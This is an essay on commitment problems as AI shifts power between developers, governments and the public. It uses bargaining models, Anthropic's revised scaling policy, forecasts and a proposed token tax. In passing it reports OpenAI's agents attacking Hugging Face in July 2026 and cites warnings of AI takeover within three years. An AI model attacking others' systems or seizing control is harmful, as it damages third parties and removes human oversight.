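The declining state fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't fear an invasion. In 1914, German leaders were willing to risk a world war partly because Russia's army was growing. Russia might have liked to promise not to push too hard in the Balkans, but nobody could have held it to that promise once it was stronger. Fearon doubts that this fear caused the war by itself, but thinks it made Germany more willing to take the risk.

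Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out how large the shift has to be. Suppose war would destroy a fraction d of whatever the two states are dividing, and the rising state's chance of winning is about to jump by Δ. If both states care enough about the future, the declining one prefers to fight now when

Δ(1 − d) > d.

If war would destroy a fifth of the total, a jump of more than 25 percentage points is enough. Powell finds the same mechanism in models of conflict inside countries, including Acemoglu and Robinson's work on why elites extended the vote.

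### A promise of 40

In this example with invented numbers, the holder and the many can produce 100 by cooperating in each of two periods. In the first period, bargaining gives the many 45. Before the second, the holder's AI improves so much that the holder can produce 95 alone, while the many can produce nothing alone. Cooperating then adds only 5, and the many get half of that, or 2.5. But before its AI improved, the holder had promised to give them 40 in the second period.

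The holder would gain 37.5 by breaking the promise. If it cares only about its own share, it will keep the promise only if the penalty for breaking it is more than 37.5. A fine of 30 would not be enough, even if the holder were certain to pay it.

Suppose the many could stop the holder's AI from improving, but only through a conflict that permanently cut output from 100 to 60. The two sides would then share the remaining output equally. The table shows the total the many would receive with one later period and with three.

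| | One later period | Three later periods |
|---|---|---|
| The holder keeps its promise | 85 | 165 |
| The holder breaks its promise | 47.5 | 52.5 |
| The holder hands over all 100 at the start, then 2.5 a period | 102.5 | 107.5 |
| The many act at the start | 60 | 120 |

With one later period, the many expect the holder to break its promise, so they do better by acting than by trusting it. Both sides end up worse off, as the many get 60 instead of 85 and the holder gets 60 instead of 115.

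The holder can sometimes prevent this by paying in advance. If it gives the many 57.5 in the first period, they will get 60 in total even if it later breaks its promise, so they no longer gain by acting. But the holder can't pay more than the 100 that exists in the first period. With three later periods, the many would get 120 by acting and at most 107.5 by waiting, so no advance payment is large enough. The longer the holder's advantage will last, the harder it is to compensate the many in advance. The holder might borrow against its future wealth to pay more, but lenders would have to wonder whether it would repay them.

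### Handing over a voice in advance

A voice in a deliberation about values is useful to ordinary people only if someone acts on the result, and most of that action would come after the power shift. Money, by contrast, is useful to them as soon as they receive it.

The holder could organize the deliberation before the shift. But if the shift were two years away, people would have two years to settle questions that MacAskill thought might take ten thousand years. The holder would also still have to carry out whatever people decided.

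Another possibility is to hand over some of the power itself. Fearon points out that a rising state can have reason to give away part of its new strength, because this may save it from attack. In older European diplomacy, a state that gained territory sometimes let its rivals make matching gains.

With AI, a party might back its promise by handing over chips. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would never use advanced AI to destroy them. One of their more speculative ideas is for the United States to keep many American AI chips in a country it has little control over and use them remotely. If the United States broke its word, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. Countries taking part in a value deliberation could hold a developer's chips on similar terms and cut off its access to them if the developer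 shut the deliberation down.

The deposit would have to be very large, because a stake that seems enormous today might be trivial to a country that AI had made far richer. Patell and Guest suggest depositing things that AI can't make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts. The developer might also take its chips back by force. The host could destroy them as soon as it noticed an attack, so the developer would have to strike the host and its other targets at the same time. It could probably do that if it had a decisive advantage. The deposit is therefore most useful if it includes so much of the developer's computing that the developer never gains such an advantage.

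A developer could also try to build the promise into its AI, so that its systems refuse to help anyone obstruct the deliberation. Those systems would have to refuse to build successors without the same restriction, which Patell and Guest expect to be extremely difficult. Outsiders would have to check that no secret data centre was running an unrestricted system. A method for making AI behaviour permanent could also lock in bad principles as easily as good ones. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) adds that AI systems able to make binding commitments could be used for extortion, since a threat that nobody can withdraw is easier to believe.

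### Why a promise might hold anyway

A promise can hold because someone else enforces it, because breaking it would damage the promiser's own aims, or because the promiser sincerely wants to keep it.

A promise can be enforced only while someone is strong enough to punish whoever breaks it. Countries often keep their word because they will deal with one another again, and a country that cheats today may suffer for it next year. Fearon shows where this fails with the example of two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Expecting to be neighbours for decades doesn't protect them, because the one who gets shot can't retaliate. A decisive AI advantage would similarly leave everyone else unable to retaliate if its holder broke a promise.

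The holder of power might still have its own reasons to keep its word. Patell and Guest think the United States would lose something by ruling as a tyrant rather than leading as a prosperous and admired country, but they doubt that this alone would be enough to make it keep its promises. Voters who gained from a broken promise to foreigners might not punish the president who broke it, and most people with a stake in a worldwide deliberation would be foreigners to any one holder.

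An honest holder cannot easily prove its sincerity by making a sacrifice before the shift, because a holder that plans to break its promise would be willing to sacrifice more. In the example, the dishonest holder has 37.5 more to gain from being left alone than the honest one. Even a sincere holder, like the well-meaning ruler in the previous section, might change or be replaced.

Waiting can still be better for the many than acting, even if they aren't certain that the holder will keep its word. With one later period, they have to think there is at least a one in three chance that it will, and with three, at least a 60% chance. Even weak reasons to trust a promise can therefore be worth having, especially if several apply at once.

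### Anthropic's pledge to pause

One of the best-known voluntary safety promises by an AI company did not last. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stricter safeguards as its models became more dangerous. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original text as saying that this "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the safeguards fell behind. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that dropped the general pledge to pause.

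Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives competition as the main reason. If one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. In a separate post, Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons:

- Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold.
- The federal government had made little progress on AI safety.
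- One company could not meet some of the strictest security requirements without help.

Anthropic's old safety policy never prevented the company from changing its mind, because the company could rewrite it. A board member wrote that the new system allowed more flexible responses than "tying [ourselves] to the mast", as Odysseus had his sailors do to him so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Under the new version, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Nobody outside the company has to agree. Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July.

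The old pledge also had an exception. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund point to a footnote that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach the same danger threshold without equivalent ones. They say many people nevertheless took the pledge to be binding, and that Anthropic failed to correct them. Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first, but decided that admitting the constraints was better than leaving in place a promise the company wouldn't follow. They still worry that other developers will use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

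Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, believes the earlier strategy of making specific commitments was a mistake. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Karnofsky did not work at Anthropic when it made those commitments. His role shows how a promise can fail even if everyone was sincere, because the people who inherit it may think it was unwise.

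This is good evidence that voluntary pledges can fail under competition, but weaker evidence about how a holder of a decisive advantage would act, since it would have no competitors to worry about. The February policy still promised a delay if Anthropic was clearly ahead and couldn't make a strong case that catastrophic risk was contained. The delay would last "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". A company far ahead of its rivals could keep this promise more easily than the old one. But Anthropic would judge for itself whether it was ahead, and the promise concerns preventing catastrophes, not sharing power.

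Anthropic has also done things that no binding promise required. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) says the company met a non-binding goal for testing its safeguards in October, almost three months early. It also voluntarily delayed its next model, initially by six weeks according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), nine months after dropping its pledge to pause. Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026) reports that its shares rose on the news. Keeping a promise is easy when investors reward it, but letting other people overrule the company's plans for advanced AI would probably be a far greater sacrifice than a six-week delay.

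### The temptation to strike first

If promises can't be trusted, the weaker side has a motive to act before power shifts. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that commitment problems create a significant risk of war before one state develops superintelligence. Experts disagree widely about how likely such a war is. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and his colleagues, who proposed deterrence by sabotage, at the high end.

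The same problem can arise inside a country. According to *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), rulers and challengers who can't trust each other's promises may see no alternative to repression or civil war. Someone might use this reasoning to justify attacking an AI company, or to justify a government crackdown on people who might resist.

There are several reasons not to draw that conclusion. The example assumed that acting always works. Suppose instead that a failed attempt leaves the many with 30 in the first period and nothing afterwards. With one later period, acting is then worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 58%, even if the many are sure the holder will break its promise. An attack on one AI company would probably have a lower chance than that, because its rivals have similar systems and would carry on. War between nuclear states could also cost far more than the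 example allows. *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?* (2021) finds that a sufficiently high cost of war stops a declining state from attacking.

The shift may also never happen. Suppose that acting would certainly work, that nobody believes the holder's promise, and that the many would get 45 again in the second period if power didn't shift. The many would do better to wait unless they thought the shift was more than about 71% likely. Patell and Guest think this kind of uncertainty makes reassurance much easier, because rivals only need to be confident enough of their safety that a war looks worse.

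Power may also shift slowly enough for the two sides to keep bargaining. In Powell's model, if war destroys a fifth of what the two states are dividing, a sudden rise in one state's chance of winning from 50% to 95% leads to war. If the same rise came in five steps of 9 points, no step would be large enough to cause a war, and the declining state would do better to concede a little each time. Repeated bargaining also lets the weaker side check whether its rival kept the last promise before conceding more. For example, a government could license a developer's data centres one at a time, approving each new one only if the developer had given outsiders the access it promised.

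A slow shift makes peace more likely, but it doesn't make the outcome fair. A state that keeps conceding may end up with very little, even if nobody attacks it. Slow change can also include sudden jumps. Powell's example is a mountain pass that gives its holder a military advantage, so losing one small piece of land changes the balance of power at once. With AI, a jump might come when a company no longer needs people to run its data centres, even if its models have been improving steadily for years.

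The weaker side can also act early without using force, by passing laws, attaching conditions to licences and contracts, or going on strike while its labour is still needed. Unlike a war, a law can be reversed if the fear behind it turns out to be mistaken. The stronger side has reason to cooperate because it wants to avoid an attack too. According to Patell and Guest, the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces during the Cold War to keep relations with the Soviet Union stable, even though other designs would have given it a better chance of winning a nuclear war.

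## When commitments would have to be secured

Ordinary people benefit from laws, licence conditions and strikes only if they know what to demand. In 2016 OpenAI was a small charity funded by donors who could probably have got almost any terms they wanted. But few people could have told them which companies would lead, how much would depend on chips, or what an outside auditor should look for. Ten years later, people know far more about AI companies but have less power over them.

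The window is the period when the many still have leverage and know enough to use it on a value deliberation. Their leverage falls as AI replaces what they provide, but they learn what to ask for as they see what AI can do and who controls it. They may spend their leverage on the wrong demands if they bargain very early, or have no way to press good demands if they bargain very late.

### Collingridge's dilemma

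David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a similar problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, people can control a new technology but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote his conclusion that by the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow". According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a technology's effects become clear only as people deploy it widely and build it into social and economic life, which also makes it hard to change.

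Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and Educational Technology*, sets out Collingridge's dilemma as a formal argument, which Collingridge himself never did. The argument is that a technology is either at an early stage, when nobody knows what to change, or at a late stage, when change is difficult, so people do badly either way. It is weak because there may be a middle stage, when people know a fair amount and can still act on it. People who could lose their bargaining power need to know whether AI will have such a stage and how long it will last.

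The late stage could be worse with AI than Collingridge's dilemma implies. Governments took lead out of petrol after cars and refineries had depended on it for decades, which was costly and slow but possible. If a company or state gained a decisive advantage, most people might be unable to change its plans at all.

### A five-year example

In this example with invented numbers, leverage starts at 100. Knowledge is the fraction of that leverage people can turn into terms they will still want later. The value of bargaining in each year is leverage multiplied by knowledge.

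| Year | Knowledge | Leverage, slower fall | Value | Leverage, faster fall | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 100 | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 80 | 24 | 50 | 15 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 50 | 30 | 15 | 9 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 15 | 13.5 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

If leverage falls slowly, people do best to bargain in year three. Bargaining a year earlier leaves them 6 worse off, and a year later 16.5 worse off. If leverage falls faster, year two is best. People who don't know how fast it will fall do better to bargain in year two than in year three if they think the faster fall is more likely than not.

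Multiplying leverage by knowledge implies that each is useless without the other, which seems roughly right. A union that could stop all AI research but had no idea what to ask for would gain little, and so would an expert nobody had to listen to.

It also assumes that people with half the leverage get half as much. That fits bargaining over money better than bargaining over a value deliberation, which a developer may either accept or refuse. If the developer would refuse unless the many had leverage of at least 60, year two would be their last chance to secure one, even if their leverage fell at the slower rate.

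The example also assumes that people learn as time passes. But they learn partly by bargaining, so if everyone waited until year three, they might know little more than in year one.

### Why leverage might rise first

Leverage may rise before it falls. AI researchers became much more valuable to their employers as the technology improved, and alarming incidents have drawn more attention from voters and politicians. If leverage runs 60, 90, 100, 40 and 5 over the five years, and knowledge grows as before, the values are 6, 27, 60, 36 and 5. Year three is still best, but bargaining a year early now reduces the value by 33, and a year late reduces it by 24.

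Public alarm grew in the second half of 2026. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, called the July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face a "little Chernobyl". In November, after Meta's Alexandr Wang wrote that superintelligence was arriving, Representative Yassamin Ansari said regulation "can't wait until 2027", Common Dreams reported. Protesters in London held a March Against AI Extinction.

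It is harder to show that alarm gives people more leverage. AI regulation was still stalled in the Senate in September. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, predicted that the public would come to see AI as a much more important issue. The survey the group used to check this showed no increase. The group called this its biggest error, though it suspects the survey was a poor measure.

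A temporary rise in leverage could also encourage people to wait too long to secure commitments. A researcher whose pay doubles every year has little reason to think her bargaining power is about to disappear, and she may recognise the peak only after it has passed.

### Whose window closes first

The many don't share a single window. The table gives rough guesses about when each group would lose most of its leverage.

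| Group | Its window closes when | Possible timing |
|---|---|---|
| Officials whose permission a developer needs | They have given it | October 2025 for the attorneys general who approved OpenAI's restructuring |
| Private investors | The developer can raise money elsewhere or live on its revenue | Mostly closed for Anthropic by November 2026 |
| Developers' employees | AI can continue research without them | Perhaps within a year or two |
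| Other workers | Capable AI and robots cost less than they do | Office workers first, then manual workers |
| Chip suppliers | The developer has enough chips or can make its own | Probably some years after AI automates research |
| Voters | Leaders no longer need people to carry out orders | After armies and ministries automate |
| Nuclear states | A rival can prevent retaliation | Later still, if ever |

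A group that will soon lose its leverage could use it to strengthen a group that will keep its leverage longer. For example, employees could demand that their company give a government regulator permanent access to its unreleased models. Astral Codex Ten suggests that an employee organisation could also help executives make credible promises, by threatening to investigate and protest if the executives break them. That would work only while the company still had enough employees to notice a broken promise.

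### Forecasts from 2027 to 2050

The AI Futures Project forecasts a milestone it calls the Automated Coder, which a company reaches when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In April 2026, forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median estimate for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

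A later update made the group's forecasts slightly shorter. It added a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers at leading companies:

1. Kokotajlo estimates that AI makes them twice as fast, a gain of 1 over working without it.
2. He thinks this gain doubles every five months.
3. He guesses that the milestone needs a speed-up of about 20 times, a gain of 19.
4. Going from 1 to 19 takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months.

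The estimated wait depends heavily on the starting speed-up and how quickly the gain grows. METR, the evaluator, found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times in one study, though it thought the study understated the true figure. Starting from 1.2 would extend the wait to about 33 months. Surveys of Anthropic's employees suggest that the gain doubles about every three and a half months, which would shorten the wait to about 15 months. However, those employees probably overestimate how much AI helps them.

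The AI Futures Project also compared events with *AI 2027* and found that progress had been about 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario. The Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace, and in early 2028 at 60%. Brendan Halstead, another of the forecasters, is more cautious and gives a 60% chance that it arrives by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035.

All these dates assume that companies move as fast as technically feasible. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some work in 2026, so the real dates may be later. Employees also wouldn't lose all their leverage as soon as the milestone was reached. A company might prefer its AI to its engineers if it had to choose, but still lose a lot if the engineers went on strike.

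Forecasts of more general AI differ even more. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), the safety researcher Paul Christiano puts the chance of superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at almost everything, at about a third within a year if development does not slow. The median expert in a Forecasting Research Institute survey in April and May 2026 expected general AI in 2050, assuming it arrives this century. The survey's definition covered AI only if it outperformed the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

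Christiano's definition is at least as demanding, so definitions can't explain the gap. Newer evidence may explain part of it. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports his view that AI produced more progress in mathematics in October 2026 than the previous decade had. He thinks the same could happen in AI research, which is messier and needs more computing power but attracts far more money. The Forecasting Research Institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

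### How long people say is left

In September 2026 members of Congress asked Hinton how long they had to act. "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year," he replied, according to NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026). Wang likewise wrote in November that how humanity acts "over the next year" would greatly affect its future.

On 13 November the leaders of the European Union's member states discussed AI as a separate strategic subject for the first time, with Hinton present. *‘Godfather of AI’ warns humanity could be ‘toast’* (Burne, 2026) reports that Hinton urged caution while the leaders debated regulation and global governance. They plan to return to the subject on 5 February 2027, according to NTV's *Yapay zekanın babasından yeni uyarı* (2026). The twelve weeks between the meetings are almost a quarter of the year Hinton gave Congress.

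Hinton's and Christiano's warnings are not independent, so together they don't amount to two separate pieces of evidence. Hinton used to say that AI might overtake people within ten years, and found it terrifying to hear Christiano say it could happen within 18 months, as Știrile ProTV's *„Nașul inteligenței artificiale” avertizează* reports.

Both men are also mainly warning about AI takeover, which the leverage objection doesn't cover. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes Christiano as saying there is a "high risk" of a takeover within three years. The deadline for bargaining among people could be earlier, because most people could lose their leverage without superintelligence. It could also be later, because a company with superintelligence might still need suppliers for some time.

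### Before anyone knows who will win

One reason to reach an agreement early is that no company or government can be sure of coming out ahead. Forethought argues that even the most powerful leaders have good reason to support safeguards against AI-enabled coups when they are behind a "veil of ignorance", meaning they don't know who will end up with power.

Suppose five developers each have a 20% chance of gaining a decisive advantage. Each values sole control at 100, being shut out at 0, and a future with a worldwide value deliberation at 30, whoever wins. Without an agreement, each can expect 20, so all five do better by agreeing to the deliberation. If one developer's chance rises above 30%, it would rather compete.

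Overconfidence could prevent the agreement much earlier. If each developer thinks its own chance is 40%, all five will refuse, although they can't all be right. Founders of AI companies may be especially prone to this mistake.

Uncertainty gives the five developers a reason to agree with one another, but not necessarily to include the public, so they might promise to divide control only among themselves. Governments, employees and voters would have to use their own leverage to extend the agreement to the public, and someone would have to be able to enforce it after one developer had won.

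### The case for waiting

Badly chosen terms could be harmful, not just worthless as the five-year example assumes. Suppose each unit of misused leverage does half as much harm as a well-used unit does good. With the slower fall, bargaining is then worth −35 in year one, −4 in year two, 20 in year three, 12.75 in year four and 2 in year five. Bargaining in year two instead of year three now loses 24, over three times as much as waiting until year four. Year three is best even if leverage falls faster.

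The United Nations Security Council shows that early terms can last. In 1945 five countries got permanent seats and a veto, and each can block changes to that arrangement. India, now the world's most populous country, was under British rule at the time and has no permanent seat. A deliberation about values that gave permanent seats to the countries and companies leading in AI in 2026 could have the same problem for much longer.

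People can also use urgency to gain power. Forethought warns that executives or officials might demand sole access to the most capable AI on security grounds. The danger they cite could be real. Christiano wants developers to pause algorithmic progress until they can protect their models and research secrets, because China might otherwise steal a superintelligence. Better security would help prevent such a theft, but if it also kept out auditors, legislators and most employees, a few people could use the AI without anyone else knowing.

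Collingridge proposed remedies that help here, though Genus and Stirling think people who cite his dilemma often neglect them. He wanted societies to keep their options open, prefer decisions they could correct, and avoid depending on a few very large units. For AI, this favours rules that expire unless a legislature renews them, and agreements that let new participants join. Emergency powers could also expire, so officials would have to justify renewing them.

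He also thought people could avoid big mistakes by learning from similar decisions about other technologies. The many already know from past assemblies and company pledges that a promise needs someone outside the company who can enforce it. They can ask for outside enforcement before they know what the next model will do.

They could also use early leverage to keep their leverage from falling. In the original example, suppose that in year two they secure a limit on automated AI research, which keeps their leverage at 80 until year four. Bargaining in year four is then worth 72, compared with 30 in year three without the limit. Even with a 50% chance that the limit fails and leverage drops to 15, waiting is worth about 43 on average. Christiano and Wiblin describe a similar plan for safety, in which developers slow down now until they have the security and governance to stop later.

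### A tax to pass early and collect later

In *Position*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) propose a commitment that governments could make now. They want research into a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text or other data that AI models process. AI companies already charge many customers by the token. With a 10% tax, a company would owe the government 10 cents for every $1 of use.

The case for acting early is that governments now rely heavily on taxing work. Irwin and colleagues use a formula from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that a government can raise from labour as a share of the economy:

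(1 − α)/(1 + ε(1 − α)).

Here α is capital owners' share of income, and ε measures how strongly taxable work responds to tax. If ε is 1, the maximum falls from 37.5% when capital owners receive 40% of income to about 9% when they receive 90%. Irwin and colleagues want laws in place before governments lose their incentive to look after citizens.

Legislators could pass a tax on AI companies while people still have leverage, but start collecting it only once AI profits or growth reach transformative levels, so that it does not discourage innovation too soon. This timing is sensible, but a government that no longer needed its people could still repeal the law before the payments began, or keep the money.

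The tax would apply where customers use the AI, so countries without an AI developer would also receive revenue. They might face pressure to drop it, as European countries did when the United States threatened tariffs over their taxes on digital services. Irwin and colleagues suggest that a group of countries act together, since the European Union has passed technology laws despite American opposition.

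For enforcement, the plan asks cloud companies to check developers' token counts. If those checks fail, it applies a standard charge for each type of model, with inspection of the model itself as a last resort. For now only full inspection would work, because researchers haven't solved the problems with the easier methods. Companies that run models on their own hardware could also escape the checks.

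The tax would cover only final consumption. If a developer sold $10 billion of AI to households and $40 billion to other businesses, a 10% tax would raise $1 billion, and the developer would owe nothing on AI it used for its own research. Irwin and colleagues designed the tax for an economy in which people remain the main consumers. Its revenue could support people through a long transition, but the tax would not restrain a holder that had stopped selling to them.

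Like oil money, the revenue would not by itself give people any leverage. The law would protect them better if it required the revenue to go into a fund that ministers couldn't control, and if courts could still enforce people's claims on that fund.

### Signs that the window is closing

Several changes would suggest that people were losing leverage, although each could have a more innocent explanation.

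| Sign | What it would suggest | Why it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes a developer's programmers about 20 times faster | Employees are losing the power to strike | Most estimates come from the developers' own staff |
| Researchers can't follow how AI builds its successors | Employees and auditors know less about what they are approving | Better tools might restore their understanding |
| A few people get sole access to the best AI | Others are losing the means to resist | The security threat may be real |
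| An army buys robots without settling whether law comes before orders | Votes and court rulings are losing their backing | The army may keep people in charge of the robots |
| A large strike barely reduces output | Workers are losing leverage | The employer may have built up stocks |
| A leading developer abandons talks on a joint agreement | It may expect to win | It may dislike the particular terms |

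Christiano told BetaKit and other media in October that people would soon find large parts of AI development extremely hard to follow and would have to rely on AI to check other AI. Military contracts and exclusive access to advanced AI might also stay secret until long after they mattered.

Information is one of the safest things to demand early, because people are unlikely to regret having it even if they later change their minds about everything else. Astral Codex Ten proposes that employees press their companies for the data needed to measure how fast AI is improving itself, and for details of how the companies divide their computing power.

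They could also decide in advance what each sign should trigger. For example, a legislature could pass a law requiring its approval for further automation of AI research once independent measurements showed a tenfold speed-up. If the legislature started debating the law only after that measurement, a developer whose speed-up doubled every five months could reach twentyfold five months into the debate.
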